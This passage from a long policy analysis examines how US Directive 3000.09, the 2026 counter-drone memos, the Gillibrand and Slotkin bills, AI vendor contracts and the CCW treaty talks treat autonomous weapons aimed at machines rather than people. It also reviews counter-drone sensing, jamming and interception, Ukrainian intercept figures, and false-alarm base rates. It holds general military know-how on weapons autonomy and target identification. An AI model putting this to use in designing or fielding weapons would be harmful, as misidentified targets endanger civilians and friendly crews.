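It is hard to say how well any of this works because the Pentagon reveals so little about it. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. An official who briefed civil society groups in January 2023 would not comment on individual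 weapons. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) called this silence a "seemingly de facto standard".

The empty record has at least two possible explanations. The review may have discouraged people from proposing risky weapons, or program offices may have described their weapons in ways that kept them out of review. The public evidence fits both. Supporters of the directive would prefer the first, and Horowitz did credit the directive with establishing a commitment to human judgment. Either way, the important decision in those years was whether a weapon needed senior review, and Human Rights Watch complains that it isn't clear who makes that decision.

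### A revision with a missed or invisible deadline

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on September 3, consistent with the early September deadline in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the best public guide to the exemptions, though it may soon be replaced.

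A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger a rapid update could pose to US troops and allies. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgment. These questions apply equally to exempt weapons. An update could loosen the rules for machine targets without changing the list of exemptions, by weakening the tests that exempt weapons have to pass.

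DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the presidential memorandum reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden years, so Gallego's worry is plausible. But a revision could also make the directive cover more systems. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would make it harder to judge a system only by the gun or missile at the end of the chain. Software that recommends targets for many weapons might help a ship defend itself one day and help a commander pick tanks to attack the next, so an exemption meant for ship defense would be hard to apply to it.

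### Counter-drone memos speed up the ordinary checks

Hegseth has already moved to speed up counter-drone weapons, ahead of the new directive. In December 2025 he replaced about ten older memos on drones over the United States with a single policy. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Pentagon), describes this as a "culture shift" that gives local commanders discretion to defend their airspace. A second memo, issued on September 28, 2026, requires officials to treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

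*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that lawyers generally get 10 days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should accept earlier test data in comparable cases, and can give temporary or conditional approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Permission to connect a tested system to military networks should take days or weeks, not months. If an official hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

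Anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. Under the corrected version of November 5, officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", a phrase Vincent quotes. Recording the harm a delay might cause is useful, because drones threaten bases and a bureaucracy that faces no consequences for waiting will often wait too long.

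The incentive seems one-sided. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* describes no similar record for an approval that later goes wrong, for example because a system brings down a medical helicopter. An official who is unsure about a weapon now has an extra reason to approve it. Still, the memo doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise public safety, and it doesn't change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone weapons. Reusing a safety review for an identical system also seems harmless, but much depends on what counts as "comparable", since a jammer tested in a desert may cause far more trouble next to a hospital.

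These memos and the directive's exemptions may each be defensible alone, but each makes the other riskier. Many counter-drone weapons are likely to skip senior review because the directive exempts jammers and supervised local defenses. The argument for exempting them is that they still face testing, safety checks and a legal review, but Hegseth wants people to finish those checks faster.

The November correction seems to have been meant mainly to change who handles the legal work. Under the September version, a deputy general counsel assigned to the Pentagon's drone programs had a role. In the corrected copy that Vincent describes, references to this lawyer are gone, including a line about help with coordinating fielding reviews, and completed legal reviews go to the General Counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. The significance of this change shouldn't be overstated,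 since the task force doesn't do the reviews itself. But its spokesman told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy", and legal objections now pass through it before reaching the General Counsel's office.

### What Congress might do instead

The directive is a department policy, so a president or defense secretary can rewrite it. Several members of Congress want to set limits in law. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026) would generally ban developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapon systems, with exceptions that closely follow the directive. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill, S. 4656, on June 2, and it went to the Armed Services Committee.

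The bill defines a materiel target as any "weapon, munition, military vehicle, military vessel, military aircraft, unmanned system, or other military object", but not "an individual". It doesn't require the vehicle, vessel or aircraft to be empty, so a supervised gun defending a base could engage an attacking bomber with a crew on board. The words "military object" exclude an airliner or a delivery van, at least as intended targets, although the bill lists "unmanned system" without the word "military".

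Section 6(d) allows semi-autonomous systems, supervised local defense of places and platforms with people in them, and non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on materiel targets. It also allows "interception of surface-to-air missiles". Ground forces fire these missiles at aircraft, so read literally, the exception protects aircraft but not cities or ships. The drafters may have meant missile defense more broadly. The interception exception is also the only one in the list that allows destructive force without mentioning supervision or selection by an operator.

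The bill has no counterpart to the 2023 exemption for uncrewed vehicles, so it would ban a supervised gun that protects only the uncrewed ship it sits on. If the ship were helping to defend a crewed one nearby, the gun could probably qualify as networked defense. The bill is stricter than the Pentagon's rules and follows the moral argument more closely, because its exception for automatic lethal defense mostly applies where people are in danger.

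Section 6(e) would require the defense secretary to certify that each exempt system has passed a legal review and realistic testing, that commanders can exercise human judgment, and that trained operators can understand and control it. It would also limit approval to defined times, places and conditions, and require the data and technology behind the weapon to be as transparent as military necessity permits. Under section 6(f), the secretary would have to send Congress the certification at least 30 days before fielding, naming the exception it relies on, the intended class of targets and how operators will supervise the weapon.

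Most of these conditions already appear in the directive, but the bill would make them law and let Congress see the paperwork. Section 3 also classes every autonomous weapon, including supervised ones, as "high-consequence" and requires written approval from an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior before operational deployment. Weapons that fall under the bill's machine-target exceptions would therefore be exempt from the ban but still need senior approval.

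The bill's drafting has two problems. Section 6(e) applies to developing an exempt system as well as using it, and one of its conditions is that the system has completed its tests. Read literally, this would stop the Pentagon from developing such a weapon until it had tested it. The conditions also cover semi-autonomous systems, which include many ordinary homing missiles, and certifying all of those would be a huge amount of work. A committee could fix both problems without changing the bill's purpose.

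Under section 8, Congress decides whether to allow weapons outside the exceptions, such as the tank-hunting munition. The Pentagon would have to explain why a semi-autonomous weapon or a human in the loop couldn't do the job, and how it would prevent "flash wars", or sudden escalation between automated systems. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. Fast-track rules limit Senate debate to 10 hours, and each authorization lasts three years. Legislators might be better placed than Pentagon officials to refuse, but they may also be slow, and the ban, unlike the directive, has no emergency waiver.

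Under Gillibrand's bill, AI used in cyber operations that are likely to affect systems outside the department would need the same senior approval as an autonomous weapon. Under a separate clause, the bill's bans don't stop the military from using AI to defend its own networks. The table compares how the directive and the bill would handle some typical cases.

| System | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Gillibrand's bill |
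|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun protecting a crewed ship from missiles | No senior review | No senior review | Allowed with certification and senior approval |
| Same gun protecting only an uncrewed ship | Senior review | No senior review | Needs approval by Congress |
| Automatic jammer used against drones | No senior review | No senior review | Allowed with certification and senior approval |
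| Munition that searches for tanks by itself | Senior review | Senior review | Needs approval by Congress |
| AI that disrupts an attacker's outside server | Not covered | Not covered | Senior approval |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (Slotkin, 2026) would forbid the Pentagon to use AI in autonomous weapons that apply "lethal force" unless people supervise them and exercise an appropriate degree of judgment. The bill doesn't list permitted targets or define "lethal force." If the phrase means force that is likely to kill someone, the bill separates an empty drone from a crewed tank better than the word "materiel" does. But soldiers often use the phrase for any weapon capable of killing, which would include a Phalanx firing at a missile.

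All other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to follow the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. This would protect the 2023 safeguards from whatever revision the Pentagon produces. It would also write the 2023 exemptions into law, including the one for uncrewed vehicles.

The defense secretary could waive these limits for up to a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances, but must certify that the weapon is no more likely than trained human operators, doing the equivalent job in equivalent conditions, to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent". This resembles Arkin's view that machines only have to do better than soldiers, but the waiver requires someone to measure the weapon's performance against theirs.

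Comparing a system's overall error rate with a human's can hide the errors people care about. Suppose a friendly patrol plane is near the ship under attack by ten fast missiles, where the operator had time to approve only two shots. If missed missiles count as errors, an operator who spares the plane but lets eight missiles through makes eight errors in 11 cases. An automatic system that destroys all ten missiles and the plane makes only one, so it passes the test easily despite killing a friendly crew. The bill would work better with separate limits for missed threats and for attacks on the wrong target. The reports to Congress would have to include evidence on misidentified targets, which might help, but only if the Pentagon doesn't combine it with other errors in one overall figure.

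The annual defense bill may have the best chance of becoming law, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, from June 2026, would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a way to terminate their engagements. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version tells the department to update the directive while considering many of the same issues. The association called the Senate provisions' path to final passage uncertain, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Ship defenses like the Phalanx already have supervision and a way to stop firing, so they could stay in service under a rule requiring both, without an exception for machine targets. An unsupervised jammer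 would be harder to fit under that rule.

### Company terms and the fight over "any lawful use"

AI companies can restrict military customers through their contracts, and some have treated machine targets as a special case. In December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced that they would work together on defenses against drones. OpenAI's policies at the time barred customers from using its models to harm people or develop weapons, but the company said the partnership complied because the work was limited to aerial threats. According to The Washington Post, some employees were unconvinced, and one asked how OpenAI would stop Anduril from using the technology against aircraft with pilots in them. A contract can limit use to uncrewed machines, but the company that supplies the model may not be able to see what its customer is shooting at.

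In his AI memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth tried to take such decisions away from vendors. The Arms Control Association describes the memo as an instruction to adopt a policy on which military uses of their models AI vendors must accept. The standard is "any lawful use". The memo did not change which weapons need senior review under the directive, but under such a contract a company cannot approve missile defense and refuse tank-hunting munitions if both are lawful.

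In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which he described as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. He said such weapons might prove important for national defense, but that today's AI models aren't reliable enough for them. As written, the refusal did not distinguish between human and machine targets.

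Anthropic seems to have been more flexible in the negotiations. The Washington Post reported an argument over whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. Pentagon officials said Amodei had told them they could call the company and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had already agreed to allow missile defense. Other press reports said its offer also covered cyber defense. So the company apparently did propose a kind of exception for machine targets, but this didn't settle the dispute. The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier wanting any say over lawful military operations, and no list of permitted targets could resolve that objection. Hegseth later labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

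OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. According to the contract language it published, the military may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The company's limit therefore depends on the government's rules, which require less human control than the wording suggests. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require an operator to control each engagement by an exempt weapon or by one that has passed senior review. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which would make it hard to run them on a drone or missile. That may be the firmer restriction, since it doesn't depend on how anyone defines autonomy. The company added that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed. If so, the 2023 exemptions would still affect how the Pentagon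 may use OpenAI's models even after a new directive replaces them.

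## What do the treaty talks say about machine targets?

The CCW talks could eventually determine which weapons states may use at all, while the Pentagon's directive mainly determines which ones senior officials have to review. In September 2026 the parties to the talks agreed by consensus on a text that seems to contain no exception for machine targets. It applies the same rules to a gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that targets people. The ICRC, several governments and many campaign groups object to this, but they want a ban on weapons like the drone rather than an exemption for weapons like the gun.

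### Two versions of the two tiers

Many of the governments that want a treaty support a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Brazil endorsed it on August 31, 2026, on behalf of 39 parties including France, Germany and Pakistan, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The African Group also wants to combine bans with restrictions, as long as these measures don't stop states from acquiring lawful weapons for their defense.

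These governments disagree about which weapons to ban. One version would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully, whatever they target, such as those whose effects can't be predicted or limited. The other would also ban every anti-personnel autonomous weapon, so a ban would depend largely on whether a weapon targets people or objects. That version would outlaw a sentry gun that picks out intruders by itself, while the first would let an army keep the gun if it could use it within the laws of war. Both versions would regulate the Phalanx rather than ban it.

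The first version adds little, since the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. That makes it easier to agree on, because a government satisfied with existing law gives up almost nothing by accepting it.

### The December 2025 draft

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 18, 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), has three clauses that matter for machine targets.

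Under the draft, a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if it can be used without killing anybody, "such as to damage or destroy objects or to cause injury". The draft therefore covers the Phalanx even if its crew only ever fires it at missiles. It is less certain that the draft covers a jammer that could never kill anyone, since the clause seems to be written for weapons that can kill but don't always do so. In September 2025 the chair tried defining "lethal" as the capacity to cause a person's death, but a later version that week left the sentence out, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

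Another clause leaves room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, without naming any. A government that wanted missile defense outside a future treaty could cite this clause. Exclusion would go much further than a looser rule, because it would exempt a ship's gun from all of the draft's conditions. Under those conditions, states should test their autonomous weapons, review whether they are legal, train the operators, make sure the weapons can be switched off in time, and investigate incidents. Supervised guns of this kind probably meet most of the conditions already, so their owners wouldn't gain much from exclusion today. It would mainly protect them against stricter conditions that negotiators might add later.

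The third clause calls on states to keep the weapons within a "defined perimeter" and to "restrict their use to military objects". It is weaker than the bans because it is in a list of measures that states "should" take. The term "military objects" is also vague. The usual legal term is "military objectives", and the draft doesn't say whether a civilian truck counts as a "military object" while it is carrying shells.

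Read literally, the clause steers autonomous weapons away from people altogether, since a soldier isn't an object. The drafters may not have intended this, as the stated purpose was only to reduce harm to civilians. Still, the clause came closer than any other operative clause in the draft to distinguishing people from objects as targets.

### What changed by September

The clause on military objects was gone by July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected to the removal and asked states to restore a clearer version. States don't appear to have done so. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) doesn't list a limit on targets among the adopted text's strong points.

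The official adoption date is Friday, September 4, although the meeting ended early on Saturday. Before the final round, In den Bosch read out how the group understood its definition, according to the United Nations transcript. On that understanding, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them.

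Being defensive therefore doesn't exclude a missile defense system from the definition. This seems like the right choice, because a government could call almost any gun defensive. However, the adopted text leaves the definition open to future understandings, so the question could come up again.

The definition still excludes weapons when people have determined the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch drew the line much as the US directive does, saying that a particular formation counts as a specific group but a category from which the system picks targets does not.

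This distinction could have odd results for missile defense. An operator who sees ten missiles on a screen and authorizes fire on all ten has arguably determined a specific group. An operator who switched the gun to automatic an hour earlier, before any missiles appeared, authorized only a category. The same gun firing at the same missiles might be an autonomous weapon in the second case but not in the first. But the chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it is one in both cases, because the gun could have run by itself either way. Delegations had argued about something similar earlier that week. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted the test to be who determines the target, not exactly when.

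Speakers also disagreed about the September 3 draft's reference to engaging a target "with force". According to the United Nations transcript for that day, Greece would have preferred "lethal force", while a speaker from Nottingham University wanted to drop "with force" because the law protects civilian objects as well as lives, however a weapon damages them. Under the September 3 wording, software that only disconnects an infected laptop would almost certainly fall outside the definition, and a jammer might too.

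Another late change did not mention targets but may matter more for machine targets than the definition does. The September 3 draft still said that weapons should be predictable, reliable and traceable, but no longer that they should be explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains none of the four terms. In den Bosch later said that the text still requires states to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, which is a less specific requirement.

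People who favor looser rules for missile defense rely heavily on the argument that it is predictable. A strict predictability requirement would have allowed a gun that fires at fast incoming missiles, but it would have been hard for a learning system that searches villages for launchers to meet. Even without mentioning machines, the requirement would have had much of the effect of an exception for machine targets.

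States also deleted a paragraph against making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons they couldn't use lawfully. Germany deeply regretted this and said the issue should return in future negotiations. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used". Norway, Switzerland and several others defended the original wording because it marked the upper of the two tiers, though Norway admitted the meaning was much the same. Russia apparently succeeded, since the next day Turkey listed two of the disputed paragraphs among those worded with "must".

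The rule on human judgment and control also changed. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The final text refers to control and human judgment, in that order. Britain supported this wording, but the speaker from Nottingham complained that "human" no longer described the control. Whatever the phrase turns out to require, it applies equally to missile defenses and anti-personnel weapons.

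### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC supports the text as a starting point but proposes two more rules. The first would ban any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

The first rule depends on what triggers the weapon, not on who dies. It would ban a sentry gun that fires at human shapes, but not a munition that targets the shape of a tank, even though the munition kills the tank's crew. The ban also covers how people use a weapon, so a ship's crew could not lawfully switch its gun to a mode that fires at swimmers.

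The ICRC supports this ban partly because of the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also warns that if anyone developed anti-personnel autonomous weapons, police and other security forces might use them too, and armed groups and criminals might obtain them. Under human rights law, police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which is very hard to reconcile with a weapon that fires whenever something matches its target profile. These reasons apply less to weapons that can only recognize missiles, because such weapons are of little use for controlling a crowd.

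The second rule is meant to reduce mistakes. Soldiers might travel in a civilian bus in the morning, making it a lawful target, and return it to civilians by noon. A weapon set in the morning to attack the bus may not detect the change. The status of a missile or a warship doesn't change so easily, and the ICRC considers the risk "significantly lower" for such objects.

Neither rule is enough on its own. The maker of a weapon that homes in on the signal of a particular kind of phone could argue that the profile represents the phone and not the person carrying it, which would make it a machine target. But a phone is not military by nature, so the second rule would stop the weapon even if the first didn't. A soldier's military radio is a harder case, since it is a military object and somebody is usually wearing it. The result would depend on how broadly courts and governments read the words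 about representing people.

These proposals are clearly looser for machine targets than for people, since states could keep using autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles. But they don't exempt machine targets. The ICRC's position paper also calls for limits on how long each weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. It would allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only with effective supervision and a way to intervene or switch the weapon off. Unpredictable weapons would be illegal whatever they attacked.

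Armed forces already do much of this. The ICRC notes that many existing autonomous weapons are fixed in place and mostly operate away from civilians, and that almost all have a supervisor who can intervene. The new rules would barely affect a warship on the open sea. They would restrict newer uses more, and counter-drone weapons may be the most awkward case. A cheap commercial drone that an army uses to spot targets is a military objective by use, not by nature. Read strictly, the second rule would forbid an autonomous gun from shooting it down, and a gun at a base near a town might fail the condition about civilians anyway. Soldiers could still attack the drone if a person selected it first. That may work against one drone, but selecting fifty could take too long.

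A treaty could add a narrow permission to target drones that are attacking or carrying weapons. The ICRC's wording doesn't contain one, and adding one would weaken the rule's main advantage, which is that the operator needn't rely on the machine to work out what an ordinary object is being used for.

### Which states want what

Sri Lanka and the Holy See were among those who wanted the September text to distinguish between people and machines as targets. Sri Lanka argued that the definition should stay neutral about targets and that a later paragraph should ban anti-personnel weapons unconditionally. France also supported a definition that doesn't prejudge which rules apply to which weapons, but we can't infer from this whether it wants such a ban.

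The Holy See went further than the ICRC and asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or "whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". The second condition could cover missile defense. A navy could not use an autonomous gun to shoot down a missile if it expected falling debris to kill even one civilian on shore, although the proportionality rule might permit the shot and the missile might kill far more people.

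It is harder to tell who wants missile defense left out. In den Bosch did not say which delegations had proposed a definition based on purpose or primary function, which would be the obvious way to exclude it. Turkey came fairly close to asking for an exclusion in its statement on September 4. It said the rules on control don't prohibit autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". Under this reading, an automatic ship's gun would be allowed but would still fall within the definition. Turkey also opposes using the text as a step toward a binding treaty.

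Russia and the United States have less reason to bargain over exceptions because they oppose binding rules. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States prefers voluntary norms. If either country came to support a treaty, the clause on excluding certain systems could quickly become more important.

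Campaigners have the opposite complaint. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) welcomed the draft as a basis for negotiation but said that states had failed to address anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which "must be prohibited". The draft has no such ban, but it covers these weapons under the same general rules as other autonomous weapons. The disagreement is over whether an autonomous weapon that otherwise obeys the law should ever target a person. Stop Killer Robots says no, and worries that talks focused on legal compliance will never get to this question.

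### The November decision

The CCW's Review Conference ran from November 16 to 21, 2026, a day longer than planned. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead gave the experts' group two more years to "elaborate" a possible agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

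The group will draft provisions in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement on treaty negotiations. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". That is at least partly fair, because the group can now draft an instrument rather than just list elements for one. But leaving the legal form open also lets governments put off the hardest choices. The ban on anti-personnel weapons, the limit to military objectives by nature and any exclusion for defensive systems remain unsettled.

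The talks work by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Such resolutions aren't binding, and states that voted for more work on autonomous weapons don't necessarily support a particular ban.

Article 8 of the CCW provides a way around the veto. Any party can propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference follows if a majority, currently 65 states, agrees. According to Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots had counted 70 parties that supported moving to negotiations by September, so there may already be a majority. Some of the 70 might hesitate to start a conference against the wishes of the United States and Russia. Even if they went ahead, a protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and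 those two governments, which most want to avoid restrictions, could stay out.

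## How reliably do counter-drone weapons identify their targets?

Identifying targets is harder for counter-drone weapons than for a ship's missile defenses. Over land, counter-drone weapons have to distinguish hostile drones from birds, balloons, delivery drones and friendly aircraft. Armed forces publish many figures on how many hostile drones they shoot down but very little on how often they shoot at something else.

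### From a radar echo to a shot

Most systems start with radar, which sends out radio waves and measures the echo. Radar works at night and in most weather, but a small drone's echo can be about as strong as a bird's, so some radars also check the echo for the flicker that spinning rotor blades add. Radio receivers detect the link between a drone and its pilot, and can sometimes identify the model or locate the pilot. They pick up nothing if the drone flies a programmed route without transmitting or is controlled through a fiber-optic cable, as many drones in Ukraine are. Cameras show what an object looks like but need a clear line of sight. Microphones pick up engine noise. Ukraine has placed thousands around the country to track the Shahed, a loud, Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers.

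Software combines these readings into a track, an estimate of one object's position and heading. It then compares the track with stored profiles of size, speed, shape or sound. This can establish that the object is probably a certain kind of drone, but the sensor data often can't show whether the drone is hostile. To tell, someone has to know which friendly units and civilians are flying in the area, or the drone has to broadcast an identity that the defenders trust.

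A jammer drowns out a drone's control link or satellite navigation, after which the drone may land, drift or fly home. Jamming does little against a drone that needs neither signal. A gun fires at the point where the drone should be when the bullets arrive. A laser heats one spot on the drone until something fails, and an interceptor drone rams the target or explodes next to it. Guns, lasers and interceptors need to track the drone much more precisely than an alarm does.

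### What Ukraine has automated

Most of Ukraine's interceptor drones rely heavily on human pilots, despite their reputation for autonomy. Typically, a radar crew passes on a rough position, and a pilot flies the interceptor there, finds the target on a video feed and decides whether to attack. C-UAS Hub, an industry website, describes many of them as quadcopters that demand skill and fast reactions, since a typical Shahed drone reaches 115 mph and faster variants an estimated 230 mph. In some newer models, software steers the last stretch after the pilot has locked onto a target. These are still semi-autonomous systems, because a person has selected the specific drone to attack. Interceptor drones, probably the most successful counter-drone weapon of the war, therefore don't need an exception for systems that only target machines.

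Automatic turrets are a better test of target identification. United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, has promoted a machine-gun turret called Sky Sentinel that is supposed to find, track and fire at drones with minimal human involvement. In that mode it would be an autonomous weapon system, but it would have some of the Phalanx's advantages because it stays in one place and a crew can switch it off. Its developers don't appear to have published how often it aims at the wrong object.

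Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civil flights since February 2022, which makes it easier for the turret to identify targets. But people still fly there. According to Ukrinform's *Up to 200 Shaheds daily*, planes and helicopters hunt Shaheds alongside interceptor drones in good weather. In bad weather, Ukrainian forces rely mainly on anti-aircraft missiles. A turret crew needs to know when a friendly helicopter is nearby, and the turret's camera may be the wrong instrument for that.

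### What the intercept rates measure

Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026 and Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, or 75%, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. The rate was 89% against conventional Shaheds and 66% against jet-powered ones. If those rates cover the same drones as the total, about 3,900 of the drones launched were jet-powered. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, put the number of jet-powered launches at about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine's overall rate was low in October mainly because Russia was launching more jet-powered drones.

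The defenders have since caught up somewhat. In one week in late November they shot down 77% of the jets and neutralized 91% of the other drones, but they did not shoot down the other 255 jets (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). In early December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80% of the jets and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

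These rates combine the work of fighter aircraft, missiles, guns, jammers and interceptor drones. The claims about interceptor drones alone are harder to reconcile. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said they flew 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and took down over 1,500 drones, or about one for every four flights, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the success rate of interceptor missions above 60%. Both could be right if crews often send several interceptors after one target, or if the council leaves out flights that never found a target.

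Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025’s interceptor drones in just four months* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister, claimed a record of more than 33,000 drones downed by interceptors in March. But Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi report that sorties rose by only about 55% that month, which would mean fewer than 10,000 flights. Fedorov must be counting something else, probably including small drones over the front line.

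Two other figures give interceptors' share of the drones destroyed. They are easy to mistake for success rates, but they leave out the drones that got through. An air force commander quoted in Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026) said interceptors accounted for 30% of the drones Ukraine destroyed by the end of winter. Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv* reports that they accounted for over 70% of the Shaheds destroyed around Kyiv in February.

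All of these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who want to reassure civilians and show allies that their money is well spent. Fedorov also says that Ukrainian factories can make two to three times as many interceptors as the forces need, so the government may also want to attract foreign buyers. But officials did publish October's poor result against jets. The trend is probably more trustworthy than any single number.

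More importantly for machine-target exceptions, an intercept rate doesn't measure mistaken attacks. A turret that shot down 91% of the Shaheds and every friendly drone within range would still have a 91% intercept rate.

### One detector, two places

A crew can trust an alarm more when a larger share of the objects in the air are hostile. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The table compares its alarms near a home base, where 10 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, and at a front, where 8,000 of 10,000 are. The last row assumes an operator needs 8 seconds per alarm, as in the earlier missile example.

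| | Near a home base | At the front |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones among 10,000 tracks | 10 | 8,000 |
| Correct alarms | about 10 | 7,920 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 99.7% |
| Time to check every alarm | 15 minutes | nearly 18 hours |

The detector works equally well in both places, but near the home base ten out of eleven alarms are false. For 99% of the alarms there to be real, it would have to flag only about one in 100,000 harmless objects, instead of about one in 100.

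The numbers are invented, but the home base is a plausible case. Americans had registered more than 1 million drones by December 2024, and thousands fly on any given day, mostly legally, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). When thousands of people in New Jersey and nearby states reported mysterious drones in late 2024, investigators found mainly authorized drones and misidentified objects. In the Middle East, by contrast, more than 115 drone or missile strikes claimed by Iran or its allies damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with US equipment, according to an Associated Press count cited by Newsweek.

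In November, Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, warned officials shopping for equipment against confusing "a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat". He told them to ask first what their threat was (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*).

If a second check were independent of the first and had the same error rates, it would raise the share of real alarms near the home base from 9% to 91%. But independence is hard to achieve by adding sensors, because a radar and a camera can both correctly identify a quadcopter without showing who owns it. A phone call to the police or the nearest airport is slower but may provide that information.

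It therefore seems reasonable to have different rules for the same weapon in different places. A gun that fires automatically at drones may be acceptable at the front but reckless beside an airport, even with the same target list. Human review is also most useful at the home base, where it takes the least time, since one person could check all the alarms there in a quarter of an hour. Directive 3000.09's exemptions from senior review, however, apply equally to a base in Texas and one in the Persian Gulf.

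Most of the harmless tracks at a front may be friendly drones, which are much harder than birds to tell apart from hostile drones. If the detector flagged 30% of them, 93% of its alarms would still be real, but the defenders could lose 600 of their own drones. An army might accept that, but not if helicopters were among the losses. The mix of traffic can also change within hours, so permission to fire automatically should expire when the attack ends.

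### A balloon and a friendly drone

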